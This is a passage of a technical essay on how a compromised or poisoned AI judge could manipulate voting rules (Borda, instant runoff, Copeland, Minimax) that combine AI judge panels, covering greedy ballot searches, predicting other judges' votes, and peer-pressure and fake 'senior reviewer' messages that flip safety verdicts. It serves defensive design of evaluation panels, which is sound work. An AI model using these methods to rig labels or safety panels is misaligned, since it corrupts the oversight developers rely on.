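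Veselova (2016), in *Does Incomplete Information Reduce Manipulability?*, studied this kind of uncertainty for three options and up to 15 voters. She counted a voter as having an incentive to lie only if lying might help and could never hurt. When voters knew only the majority matrix, the manipulability index was zero for instant runoff and very high for Borda. In this case, under Borda with three voters, some voter had an incentive to lie in every profile if voters compared sets of tied winners by their worst member first.

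Under Borda, the attacker mostly needs to know which rival to bury, and the majority matrix is a good guide. Under instant runoff, knowing all the first places isn't enough, because the attacker also needs to know where each ballot goes when its top response is eliminated. Veselova showed that under instant runoff, a voter needs the full set of ballots to always be able to work out the effect of a changed ballot.

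The networks did make some gains against instant runoff when given the majority matrix, because they maximised their average result and could accept a lie that sometimes backfired. Knowing only the sincere winner was more useful, letting them capture 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain under instant runoff, but almost nothing under Minimax or Split Cycle. This knowledge can help because, in the example, an attacker that learns C, its last choice, is going to win can switch to B without risking a worse result.

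Instant runoff is therefore a reasonable choice against an attacker who knows little about the other judges. If the attacker can predict the other judges' ballots, for instance by running copies of the same models, they can gain less from strategic ranking under Minimax or Split Cycle.

### How many voters an attacker must capture

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, instead measured how many voters an attacker must control. They treated the tasks in a benchmark as voters and the AI models on its leaderboard as candidates. The attacker is a developer who trains a target model on the test data for some of the tasks. In the experiments, this gives the target a perfect score on those tasks and changes nothing else. For each model, the researchers found the fewest tasks its developer would have to train it on to put it first.

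The comparison covers four ways of combining results. The mean and the median combine a model's scores across tasks. Under pairwise majority, the target must match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on a task, averaged across tasks. If no models tie on any task, it gives the same ranking as a Borda count.

The table gives the median number of tasks across all targets and across the quarter of models with the highest average scores. The BIG-Bench Hard data covered 4,507 models on 24 reasoning tasks. The data for MMLU, a set of exam questions, covered 22 models on 57 subjects.

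| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard, all models | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13 | 9 | 16 | 6.5 |
| Median | 12 | 10 | 23 | 9.5 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 12 | 29 | 18 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 18 | 44.5 | 21 |

Mean win rate was the hardest rule to rig for a typical target, requiring 92% of the tasks on BIG-Bench Hard and 78% on MMLU. Finding the smallest set of tasks is NP-hard under this rule, but standard optimisation software solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks.

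Simple arithmetic explains most of the gap. Suppose the target beats half the other models on every task and the leader beats 95% of them. Each captured task raises the target's win rate on that task to 100%, so the target needs about 90% of the tasks, or 22 out of 24, to match the leader's average win rate. Under pairwise majority, half the tasks are always enough, because the target then matches or beats every rival on that half. Under the mean, the leader may score far below 100%. If the target averages 50% and the leader 70%, perfect scores on 40% of the tasks are enough to catch up.

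Gordienko and colleagues also adjusted for how much room each target had to improve. On BIG-Bench Hard, this narrowed the gap between mean win rate and the mean, which scored 0.92 and 0.81 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. The raw counts probably understate the work a real developer would need to do, since training on leaked data may raise scores only partly and can lower them on other tasks.

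### Why Borda is both easy and hard to rig

Borda is one of the easiest rules for a single strategic voter to exploit. Mean win rate ranks models the same way, yet it is the hardest benchmark rule to rig, mainly because a developer can only raise its own model. Training that model doesn't change how the others compare with each other, so the developer can't bury a rival below them.

Suppose all five judges on a panel would accurately rank eight responses in the order A to H. The table shows how many judges an attacker must control to make a particular response the outright winner.

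| Attacker's favourite | Rule | Judges needed if the attacker can only raise it | Judges needed if the attacker can also bury rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, second on every ballot | Borda | 3 | 1 |
| B, second on every ballot | Copeland | 3 | 3 |
| H, last on every ballot | Borda | 5 | 3 |
| H, last on every ballot | Copeland | 3 | 3 |

Moving B above A on one ballot takes only one point from A, while moving A to the bottom takes seven. Under Copeland, moving A to the bottom achieves no more than placing B just above it, because only the direction of each comparison counts.

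How hard a rule is to rig also depends on which candidate the attacker promotes. When the attacker can only raise its favourite, Borda is harder to rig than Copeland for H, which starts last, but no harder for B, which starts second. The benchmark results have the same pattern. Most of the 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard are far from the top, which favours mean win rate. Among the top quarter on MMLU, its lead over pairwise majority shrinks to 21 subjects against 18. On BIG-Bench Hard, mean win rate was slightly easier to rig for the few models closest to the top, since 0.49% of all models could reach first place with five tasks or fewer, compared with 0.33% under pairwise majority.

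A compromised judge can bury rival responses, so the single-voter results apply to it. The benchmark results are closer to an attack through the text of a response, which raises only the response that contains it. Borda makes it hard for such an attack to carry a poor response to the top, but it is a bad choice if one judge may be corrupt and two responses are close.

### From simulated voters to AI judges

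None of these experiments used ballots from AI judges. The simulated voters probably disagree more than honest judges do, especially in the uniform model. The networks gained less when the voters shared a reference ranking, but the differences between rules stayed much the same. A strategic judge on a real panel is therefore likely to gain less than in the uniform model, and the order of the rules by gain is likely to be similar.

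*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) tested how often some group of voters could gain by misreporting together, using Netflix film ratings and ballots from political elections. Manipulation was possible much less often in the elections, but the order of the rules was nearly the same in both datasets. Instant runoff was the most resistant, followed by Minimax and similar rules, and Borda was among the least resistant.

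Durand explains the order with a model in which each voter adopts one shared ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. In a large electorate, manipulation almost always fails once θ passes a threshold that depends on the rule. With five candidates, the threshold is 50% for Borda, 25% for Copeland, 23% for plurality and 14% for Minimax. For instant runoff, any positive θ is enough. A clear front-runner protects all five rules, but Borda needs at least twice as much agreement as any of the others.

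These thresholds apply to large electorates and groups of any size, so they don't directly give the risk from one judge on a panel of five. They also don't settle whether instant runoff or Minimax is better for a panel, since Holliday and colleagues found that a single fully informed voter gains more under instant runoff.

The simulations also draw the manipulator's preferences from the same distribution as everyone else's, whereas a compromised judge's preferences come from the attacker. If the attacker wants a response that every honest judge ranks last, it will rarely succeed under any rule, so the simulated average overstates its gain. But the average may understate the gain of an attacker that backs a strong second choice on every item.

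## Is it hard to compute the manipulating ballot?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that a manipulating ballot sometimes exists, but the attacker still has to find it. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) suggested using that difficulty as a defence. A voting rule might make votes easy to count but a manipulating ballot so hard to compute that a voter has no practical choice but to vote sincerely. They assumed the manipulator could learn every other ballot for free, so the protection would come only from the difficulty of the computation.

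The idea started a branch of research, but it doesn't protect a panel of labelers. The hardness results apply to elections with many candidates, and a compromised judge ranking four or five responses can try every ballot.

### A greedy search for the ballot

Bartholdi and colleagues began by showing that a simple procedure finds a manipulating ballot, if one exists, under many common voting rules. The attacker puts its favourite at the top of the ballot and fills the other places from the top down. At each place, it puts any remaining response that doesn't stop the favourite from winning. If no response fits, no ballot can make the favourite win.

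The five-judge Borda election in which the attacker buried A shows the steps. The honest judges give A 11 points, B 9, C 3 and D 1. The attacker wants B to win, and ties go to A.

| Place | Points | Response tried | Its total | B's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | B | 12 | 12 | Placed |
| 2nd | 2 | A | 13 | 12 | Rejected, A would win |
| 2nd | 2 | C | 5 | 12 | Placed |
| 3rd | 1 | A | 12 | 12 | Rejected, A would win the tie |
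| 3rd | 1 | D | 2 | 12 | Placed |
| 4th | 0 | A | 11 | 12 | Placed |

The search ends with B, C, D, A, the strategic ballot from the earlier example. After placing the favourite, the search needs at most *m*(*m* − 1)/2 tests for *m* responses. For eight responses, that is at most 28 tests, compared with 40,320 possible rankings.

Bartholdi and colleagues counted a tie for first place as a win, so their version of the test would have accepted A in third place. An attacker who faces a fixed tie-break only has to include it in the test, where it works like an extra fraction of a point for the response it favours.

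The search always finds a winning ballot, if one exists, when the rule meets two conditions. First, the rule gives each response a score and elects the one with the highest score. Second, a response's score depends only on which responses the manipulator's ballot ranks below it, and never falls when responses are added to that group.

To see why, suppose the search gets stuck even though some ballot would elect B. Let X be the unplaced response that the winning ballot ranks highest. That ballot ranks all the other unplaced responses below X. If the search puts X in the next place, only those responses end up below it, so X scores no more than it did on the winning ballot. B is at the top, so it scores at least as much as it did on the winning ballot. B therefore still beats X, so the search could have placed X and was not stuck.

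Plurality, Borda, Copeland and Minimax all meet the two conditions. Any weighted sum of their scores does too, so a developer can't make the search fail by combining these rules.

An attacker who only wants one response to lose needs even less computation. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* that, under rules of this kind, the attacker only has to put the unwanted response last and try each of the others in first place. With four responses, that means testing three ballots, and if all three fail, no other ballot will work.

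### Rules that defeat the greedy search

Bartholdi and colleagues then looked for a rule that is easy to count but hard to manipulate, and found second-order Copeland, which was used in chess. It breaks ties in Copeland score by adding up the Copeland scores of the rivals each response has beaten. The greedy search fails here because ranking a response higher can also raise the tie-break totals of every rival that beat it, so even putting the favourite first can help its competitors.

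The proof turns a logic puzzle, a form of 3-SAT, into an election. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each containing three terms, where a term is a variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause has at least one true term.

In the election, each clause is a candidate, and each variable is a pair of candidates, one for the variable and one for its negation. The other voters split evenly on every such pair, so the manipulator's ballot decides which of the two wins. Each clause candidate has beaten only the three candidates for its own terms, and it catches up with the manipulator's favourite only if all three win their undecided contests. If a term counts as true when its candidate loses that contest, the favourite wins outright exactly when every clause has a true term. A fast method that always found the manipulating ballot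 would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

This proof constructs elections that are very different from a labeler panel. They have *n*(*n* − 1) voters for *n* candidates, so 20 responses would need 380 judges.

Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that instant runoff is also hard to manipulate in this sense, and argued that it was apparently the only voting scheme in use with that property. Walsh's 2011 survey, *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?*, adds Nanson's rule and Baldwin's rule. Baldwin's rule repeatedly removes the response with the lowest Borda score. Under Borda, the problem is easy for one manipulator but hard for two who must coordinate their ballots. This hardness makes little difference in practice, because a simple greedy method needs at most one more manipulator than the best possible plan.

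### What NP-hardness guarantees

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes". Deciding whether a manipulating ballot exists is in NP because checking a ballot only requires counting the votes. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem in NP, and nobody has found an efficient algorithm for one. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026, when Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*.

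NP-hardness describes how the work grows on the worst inputs of each size as the input grows without limit. Instant runoff is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow, but if that number has a fixed limit, an efficient algorithm exists however many people vote. Conitzer and Sandholm call NP-hardness "only a weak guarantee", because a rule can be hard to manipulate in infinitely many elections and still be easy to manipulate in most.

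Some researchers relied on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found algorithms that refute it, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents one of them. This does not affect the theorems that manipulation is NP-hard. Claims that finding the ballot must take exponential time are no longer supported if they relied on the hypothesis, though they could still be true.

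The new algorithms don't give attackers a faster search. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm applies to 3-SAT and its close relatives but not to NP problems in general, because translating other problems into 3-SAT can add too many variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

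### Trying every ballot

With *m* responses, one judge has *m*! possible rankings. The times below assume a program that counts a million small elections per second.

| Responses | Rankings | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | Less than a millisecond |
| 5 | 120 | Less than a millisecond |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 3.6 seconds |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 8 minutes |

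Conitzer and Sandholm point out that when the number of candidates is fixed, a single voter with full information can list every ballot and test each one. This works against any rule whose winner is easy to calculate, including instant runoff and second-order Copeland.

Manipulation can be hard even with few candidates if the votes in a coalition have different weights. Suppose an attacker controls several weighted judges on a Borda panel and wants P to beat two strong rivals, A and B. Every compromised judge ranks P first, and they must divide their second-place votes between A and B so that neither gets too many points. In the elections that Conitzer and Sandholm construct, this is possible only if the compromised judges' weights can be split into two groups with equal totals. Deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split this way is NP-hard.

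Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm's *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?* identifies, for each rule, the number of candidates at which it becomes hard in this sense for a coalition to make a particular candidate win.

| Rule | Candidates needed for NP-hardness |
|---|---|
| Borda, instant runoff | 3 |
| Copeland, Minimax | 4 |
| Knockout with the schedule drawn after voting | 7 |
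| Plurality, knockout with a known schedule | Never hard |

A developer who weights judges by their past accuracy could face such a coalition. But the problem becomes hard as the number of colluding voters grows, and a panel has very few. Two compromised judges who rank four responses have 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of ballots to test. Three who rank five responses have about 1.7 million combinations, which the same program would test in two seconds.

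The problem can also be hard when the attacker has only probabilities for the other ballots and must calculate how likely each response is to win. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this calculation can be NP-hard if voters have different weights, or if some voters are certain to submit identical ballots. On a five-judge panel with four responses, the honest judges can submit 24⁴ = 331,776 combinations of ballots. Testing all 24 of the attacker's ballots against each combination takes about 8 million elections, or eight seconds. Uncertainty therefore doesn't make the calculation slow on such a panel, though it may still lead the attacker to choose the wrong ballot.

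The last option is to randomise the rule after the judges have voted. In a knockout with seven responses, the attacker must consider 5,040 rankings under each of 315 possible schedules, or about 1.6 million elections. Walsh describes a similar idea, in which a preliminary round pairs off the candidates and removes the loser of each pair. Adding this round to plurality makes manipulation NP-hard if voters know the pairings in advance, and harder still if the draw comes later. With four responses there are only three ways to draw the pairs, so a judge has 72 combinations of ranking and draw to check. A late draw can still spoil an attack because a ballot that works for one set of pairings may fail for another, but this protection doesn't come from the added complexity.

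### How often the search is hard in larger elections

Some developers might ask judges to rank dozens of responses, and trying every ballot would then take far too long. Even then, it appears easy in most elections either to find a manipulating ballot or to recognise that none exists.

Part of the evidence is theoretical. Friedgut and colleagues' theorem on random misreports with three options, described earlier, suggests that a voter could look for a manipulation simply by trying random ballots. Xia and Conitzer proved a similar result, under different assumptions, for instant runoff with three or more candidates, rules like Borda with four or more, and Copeland with five or more.

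Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel extended the approach to neutral rules with four or more candidates, and concluded that computational hardness can't hide manipulations completely. Mossel and Rácz then removed the neutrality requirement, which matters for panels because a fixed tie-break treats responses unequally. They showed that the share of profiles open to manipulation shrinks at most polynomially as the numbers of voters and candidates grow, unless the rule is close to one that nobody can manipulate.

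These theorems describe how the share changes as elections grow, and they give almost no information about small ones. For five voters and four candidates, the lower bound in Mossel and Rácz's theorem is about 10⁻¹⁸⁶, even for a rule as far as possible from being strategyproof. Aleskerov and colleagues' counts for small electorates showed that the true share is far higher. On a panel, checking every ballot answers the question.

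Walsh (2010) also tested the problem by experiment in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, using instant runoff because it is one of the few common rules that are NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate. Instead of listing rankings, the program runs the election one elimination at a time and branches only when the manipulator's vote could change which candidate is eliminated.

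The thirteen-judge instant runoff election described earlier shows how much computation this saves. Among the twelve honest judges, D has six first places, B and C have three each, and A has none. A goes out first however the attacker votes. B and C are then level, so the attacker's vote decides which of them survives. D wins if B survives, and C wins if C does. The program therefore has to follow only two branches instead of testing all 24 rankings.

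Once the manipulator commits its vote to a candidate, the vote stays there until that candidate is eliminated, so at least one round offers no choice. In the worst case, the number of branches therefore grows by a factor of about 1.62 with each extra candidate. This is still exponential, though slower than the growth in the number of rankings, and 128 candidates could produce more than 10²⁶ branches.

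The actual searches were far shorter. Walsh generated 1,000 elections for each combination of sizes, with up to 128 voters and 128 candidates, and tested whether one extra voter could make a randomly chosen candidate win. With 128 of each and random rankings, the program took about 159,000 steps and 177 seconds on average, on an ordinary computer of the time. The number of steps grew by a factor of only 1.008 for each extra candidate. Long searches occurred mainly in elections with many voters and many candidates, where a single voter had very little chance of changing the result.

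Agreement between voters made the search easier still. When Walsh drew the ballots so that a second voter had a 50% chance of copying the first, the growth factor fell to 1.001. Honest judges who read the same responses also tend to agree, so their elections are probably closer to these than to the random ones. Walsh got similar results with votes from ten teams of scientists who ranked 32 trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft, and from a university hiring committee. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009), an earlier account of these experiments, conjectures that it is easy to compute whether one voter can manipulate any given instant runoff election with up to a hundred voters and candidates.

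### Can a language model find the ballot by itself?

The calculations so far assume that the attacker uses a program. A language model that answers directly from a description of the election has to work out the ballot itself, and it might get the arithmetic wrong. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues built their benchmark to measure this ability. It has 600 elections with five voters and three to five candidates, spread evenly over plurality, Borda, approval voting (in which each voter names any number of acceptable candidates), instant runoff and Copeland. In half of them, the model's voter can gain by misreporting. The exact search checks at most 120 rankings per election.

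The test is designed for four model configurations and four prompts. One prompt asks the model to vote according to its true preferences, one tells it to get the best winner it can, one reminds it that honest voting matters, and one casts it as an expert in voting theory. The paper contains no results from language models, only baseline scores from simple strategies.

The most useful of these is a ballot picked at random, which succeeded 22% of the time in elections where a manipulation existed. A model has to do clearly better than that to show any skill.

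| Rule | Random ballots that succeed when a manipulation exists |
|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 29.9% |
| Plurality | 26.9% |
| Copeland | 21.7% |
| Approval | 18.7% |
| Borda | 12.8% |

On panels of this size, a rule's theoretical difficulty is a poor guide to how likely a random ballot is to manipulate it. Instant runoff is the only rule in the table that is NP-hard for one voter to manipulate, yet random ballots succeed most often under it. They succeed least often under Borda, which the greedy search handles easily. A successful Borda ballot often needs both the favourite near the top and a particular rival near the bottom, as in the earlier example, where only two of 24 rankings worked.

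Random ballots are still a bad strategy because many of them backfire. In the elections open to manipulation, they improved the winner's position in the voter's true ranking by an average of only 0.05 places, compared with 1.26 for the exact search.

A judge model's reasoning ability limits the attack only if the attacker cannot run code. A dishonest supplier that hosts the judge can pass the other ballots, or a prediction of them, to a short script and return the ranking it finds. Conitzer and colleagues pointed out that an expert can write a voting program once and copy it to any number of software agents.

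The attacker could also compute the best ballots in advance. If it doesn't matter which judge cast which ballot, four honest judges who rank four responses can produce 17,550 different sets of ballots. Finding the best reply to every set takes about 421,000 simulated elections, and the compromised judge can then look up its ballot in a table.

An attacker who poisons a judge's weights but has no access to it afterward has fewer options, because the developer runs the model and may not give it tools. Without tools, the model has to rely on whatever strategy it learned in training, and a fixed habit of burying the strongest rival is more likely to work under Borda than under instant runoff.

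## Does it help to hide the rule or the other ballots?

A compromised judge that knows the rule and the other ballots can find its best ballot in a fraction of a second, so a developer might try to withhold both. Cryptographers faced the same choice, and in 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not need to be secret and must cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. Under the modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle, designers assume that the adversary knows the whole system except for a key, a short secret that users can easily replace.

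The same reasoning applies to panels. The engineers who run a labeling system know its voting rule, and the builders of the panels described earlier published theirs. A voting rule also makes a poor secret key, because there are only about ten sensible choices and replacing a leaked rule changes the labels that honest judges produce. Secrecy could still slow an attacker, and researchers have measured by how much.

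### A voter who doesn't know the rule

Holliday and Pacuit studied a voter who sees every other ballot but knows only that the voting rule belongs to a certain set. They call a lie a *sure* manipulation if it improves the outcome under every rule in the set, and a *safe* one if it never worsens the outcome and improves it under at least one rule. It is an *expected* manipulation if, given the odds of each rule, it is more likely to improve the outcome than to worsen it.

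With three candidates and four voters, some voter can gain by lying in 25% of profiles under Borda and in 15% under Strict Nanson, Holliday and Pacuit's name for the version of Nanson's rule described earlier. They proved that with three candidates and four or more voters, no profile allows a sure manipulation if voters can't tell which of the two rules applies. With three candidates, hiding only the tie-break also rules out sure manipulation under Borda.

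The protection fails in larger elections. With four candidates and three voters, sure manipulation is possible again even if the voter must also allow for two more rules. In another of their examples, four judges rank four responses. The honest judges submit B, D, C, A; C, A, B, D; and C, A, B, D. The compromised judge's sincere ballot is A, B, C, D, and C, its third choice, wins alone. If it copies the first honest judge's ballot, B, its second choice, ties with C. Both results are the same under all ten of the rules they considered that don't simply declare a tie whenever there is no Condorcet winner, so the attacker doesn't need to know which of the ten applies. Adding voters and candidates extends the example to arbitrarily large elections.

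Some of the gains from secrecy are also available without it. With three candidates and seven voters, leaving voters unsure whether the rule is plurality or instant runoff cuts the share of profiles open to sure manipulation from 29% under plurality to 9%. Instant runoff alone also gives 9%, so a developer who adopted it openly would do just as well.

Hiding the rule can even make safe manipulation more common. With seven voters, it is possible on more profiles when the rule might be Borda or instant runoff than when voters know it is Borda or know it is instant runoff. Holliday and Pacuit also point out that a voter can draw conclusions from the set of possible rules. If hiding the rule helps only a designer who means to use Borda, the voter can infer that the rule is Borda.

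*Manipulation Under Voting Rule Uncertainty* (Elkind and Erdélyi, 2012) studies whether a voter can find one ballot that makes a chosen candidate win under every rule on a list. The greedy search from the previous section still works for Borda, Copeland, Minimax and similar rules, as long as each candidate the voter places would stay behind the chosen candidate under every rule on the list.

If an attacker knows only that the rule gives fixed points for each rank, infinitely many rules are possible, but it needs to check only *m* − 1 of them for *m* responses. With four responses, the three rules to check give one point to each judge's top response, top two or top three. A response that wins outright under all three wins under every rule of this kind. If the rule could be either Borda or instant runoff, the search becomes NP-hard, but on a small panel the attacker can test all 24 rankings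 of the four responses under every rule on its list.

### When a lie may backfire

Often no single ballot works under every rule, so the attacker has to gamble. Holliday and Pacuit give an example with five voters and three candidates. The four honest judges rank the candidates A, C, B; B, A, C; C, B, A; and A, C, B. The fifth judge, which the attacker controls, prefers C, then B, then A. Suppose ties go to A.

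| Fifth judge's ballot | Winner under Borda | Winner under instant runoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere: C, B, A | C | A |
| Strategic: B, A, C | A | B |

No other ballot does better than these two under either rule. Hiding the rule helps here, because an attacker who knows the rule can always keep A from winning, while one who thinks the rules are equally likely expects A to win half the time with either ballot. The attacker who doesn't know the rule should vote sincerely, because C is worth more to it than B.

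How well hiding the rule protects the panel depends on the odds of each rule being used. If the attacker values B 80% as much as C and A at nothing, lying benefits it on average once the chance of instant runoff exceeds 56%. But unless instant runoff is certain, the lie might not help and could leave the attacker worse off, so the more cautious tests would never count it.

Caution makes sense for many human voters. Holliday and Pacuit justify the strictest test with a hiring committee whose members know each other's true opinions, so an insincere ranking carries a social penalty. A compromised judge votes on thousands of items, and a lie that backfires loses the attacker one label unless it exposes the judge. The relevant test is therefore whether lying benefits the attacker on average, given the size of each gain and loss and any added risk of detection.

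Voting on thousands of items also gives the attacker time to learn the rule. Suppose two rules pick different winners on 10% of items. If the attacker can see the ballots and winners for 50 items, the chance that the two rules agree on all of them is about 0.5%. A judge normally doesn't see the panel's verdicts, but an attacker can get them from a published dataset or an insider. Once the attacker knows the rule, it can exploit it on every later item.

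### What a voter needs to know about the other ballots

Hiding the other ballots looks more promising than hiding the rule, because there are far more possible combinations of ballots than rules. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia proved in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (2011) that a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots has no safe lie under any Condorcet method. A lie is safe if it never gives a worse result than the sincere ballot, whatever the other ballots are, and sometimes gives a better one. This guarantee disappears when the voter knows all the other ballots, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies.

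Under plurality, a voter that knows only its own preferences has another reason to hesitate before voting strategically. *How does uncertainty about other voters determine a strategic vote?* (Bakhtiari, van Ditmarsch and Saffidine, 2018) shows that such a voter can never be certain that a manipulation will succeed, because every other voter might share its favourite, which would then win anyway.

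Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, count the fewest other ballots a voter must know to have a safe lie. For plurality, this is about half the number of voters.

Yoshimura (2026) proved in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* that no rule in a broad family can do better than half the panel, rounded up. The family covers rules that use only first choices, treat voters equally, elect any unanimous favourite, and never make a winner lose because a voter switches to it. On a five-judge panel, the limit is three of the other four ballots.

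Suppose a five-judge panel uses plurality, ties go to C, and the attacker prefers A, then B, then C. It learns that three of the four honest judges voted for C, C and B. If it votes for A, C wins whatever the last judge does. Voting for B is never worse for the attacker, because B wins if the last judge also chose B, and C wins otherwise.

Under other rules, the attacker needs much less information. Suppose a default response wins unless all five judges vote for the same alternative. Few profiles are open to manipulation under this rule, but one leaked ballot can be enough. If the attacker sees a vote for its second choice, its favourite can no longer win unanimously, so it can safely vote for the second choice too. Yoshimura argues that a rule with few opportunities for manipulation may still make each of them easy to exploit safely.

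All these results assume a voter who refuses any risk. Hartman and colleagues note that the classic definition of a manipulable rule also covers a voter who is willing to guess. An example in *Strategic voting and the logic of knowledge* (van Ditmarsch, Lang and Saffidine, 2013) shows how much this matters. Three judges rank four responses under the Borda rule, and the attacker prefers C, then B, then A, then D. The attacker knows the honest ballots except for whether one judge ranks D above A.

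| Attacker's ballot | Winner if the judge prefers D to A | Winner if the judge prefers A to D |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere: C, B, A, D | B | B |
| C, A, B, D | C | A |
| C, D, B, A | D | C |

The attacker knows that some lie would elect C, but each lie backfires in one of the two cases, so an attacker that avoids all risk votes sincerely. If the attacker values the responses at 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 in its order of preference, the second ballot has a higher average value than the sincere one whenever the judge is more likely than not to prefer D to A. An attacker that mostly wants C and cares little about the others would lie on much weaker evidence.

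The same rule can pass one standard and fail the other. According to *Strategic Voting with Incomplete Information*, plurality is immune to safe lies when the voter knows only which candidate wins each head-to-head contest. With the same information, the larger neural networks described earlier learned to gain something on average under every rule tested, including plurality. A proof that a partly informed voter has no safe lie therefore gives little assurance that a compromised judge can't gain by lying.

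### Can the attacker predict the other ballots?

The other ballots on an AI panel are less secret than those in a public election. Some panels, such as the diagnosis panel described earlier, consist of commercial models that anyone can query. A dishonest supplier that receives an item can run it through the other models before returning its own ballot. If the models' answers vary from run to run, the supplier can query them several times and estimate the odds of each ballot. A poisoned judge that runs on the developer's computers can't do this.

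Judges also make similar mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items with three possible labels, using the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.39. Kohli calculated the number of effective votes as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where *k* is the number of judges, which gives 2.18 for this panel. When judges instead chose the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel had 1.99 effective votes.

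The number means that averaging the nine judges' errors removes only about as much noise as averaging two independent judges' errors would, not that an attacker who sees two ballots can work out the other seven. On the three-label task, all nine judges agreed on only 319 of the 1,000 items, so an attacker who assumed that everyone voted as its own judge did would have been wrong about at least one judge on the other 681.

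Correlated errors help an attacker guess when the others are wrong. Suppose two judges each err on a third of items, and their errors have the average correlation Kohli reports. When one is wrong, the other is wrong about 59% of the time.

Most of the predictability, however, comes from the judges' accuracy. Two judges that each pick the better of two responses 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs if their errors were independent, and on 90% if their errors had a correlation of 0.44. The attacker can predict ballots best on easy items, where the honest judges agree and one vote rarely matters, and worst on items where they split and its vote could decide the result.

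Hiding the prompt may not protect the ballots either. Rewording Kohli's prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the models' answers left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. This suggests the judges' shared mistakes don't depend on the exact wording, although Kohli measured the correlation only across the whole panel, so individual judges may still have changed their votes.

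Choosing judges from different suppliers doesn't prevent imitation. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker that can't query one of the judges may be able to use another supplier's model as a rough substitute. None of this evidence covers full rankings, which are harder to predict exactly than a choice between two or three labels.

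### When judges see each other's verdicts

Some systems let judges discuss an item or read earlier verdicts before they vote. The last judge to vote then knows all the other ballots, like the last member of Holliday and Pacuit's hiring committee to report a ranking. In the three-judge Borda example, the last judge would know which case it faced and could make C win in both.

The first judge to vote has a different advantage, because it can influence the others. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, asked six open-weight models to label items from six safety datasets as safe or unsafe. Each judge answered alone, then again after reading a message in which six peers either abstained or all gave the wrong label. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six judges called it unsafe. The table shows how often the panel flagged harmless items.

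| What the judges saw | Average judge | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who said "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

Majority voting corrects mistakes only when most judges are right. The message made most of them wrong on nearly every harmless item, so voting turned an average error rate of 87.5% into a complete failure.

Hu and Qu wrote the peers' votes themselves rather than using real votes by panel members, and a single compromised judge would normally supply only one vote. In a separate test on four of the models, one peer who said "unsafe" raised the share of judges who switched from a correct "safe" by about 12 percentage points. In a panel of four honest judges who are each right 80% of the time and one compromised judge that always votes for the wrong answer, the error rate would be 18%. It would rise to 34% if seeing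 the compromised judge's vote also turned 12% of the honest judges' correct votes into wrong ones.

When a judge's verdict differed from the peers' label, the judge switched 75% of the time if that label was "unsafe" but only 17% of the time if it was "safe". An attacker who wants a model to refuse harmless requests would therefore gain more from visible votes than one who wants harmful answers to pass. The second attacker could instead pose as a senior reviewer. A message from a supposed senior reviewer calling harmful items safe changed some verdicts of four of the six judges, and almost all the verdicts of one.

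Newer models were also susceptible. In a smaller test on harmless items, the six wrong peers changed between 8% and 20% of GPT-4.1-mini's correct verdicts and between 12% and 58% of GPT-5.4-mini's, depending on the dataset. Telling a judge to think independently afterwards restored only 44% of the changed verdicts in the one model with enough cases to measure. Hu and Qu suggest giving each judge a separate context, which prevents its peers' verdicts from swaying it. This also removes the last voter's advantage and, unlike a secret rule, works even if the attacker knows about it.

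### Drawing the rule or the panel at random

A developer can also create uncertainty openly, by announcing that a coin toss will choose between Borda and instant runoff after the judges vote. In the earlier five-judge example, the attacker then faces the same table and odds as when the rule was secret, and does no better. The attacker might discover a secret rule, but it can't learn the result of a toss that hasn't happened, and the developer tosses again for every item.

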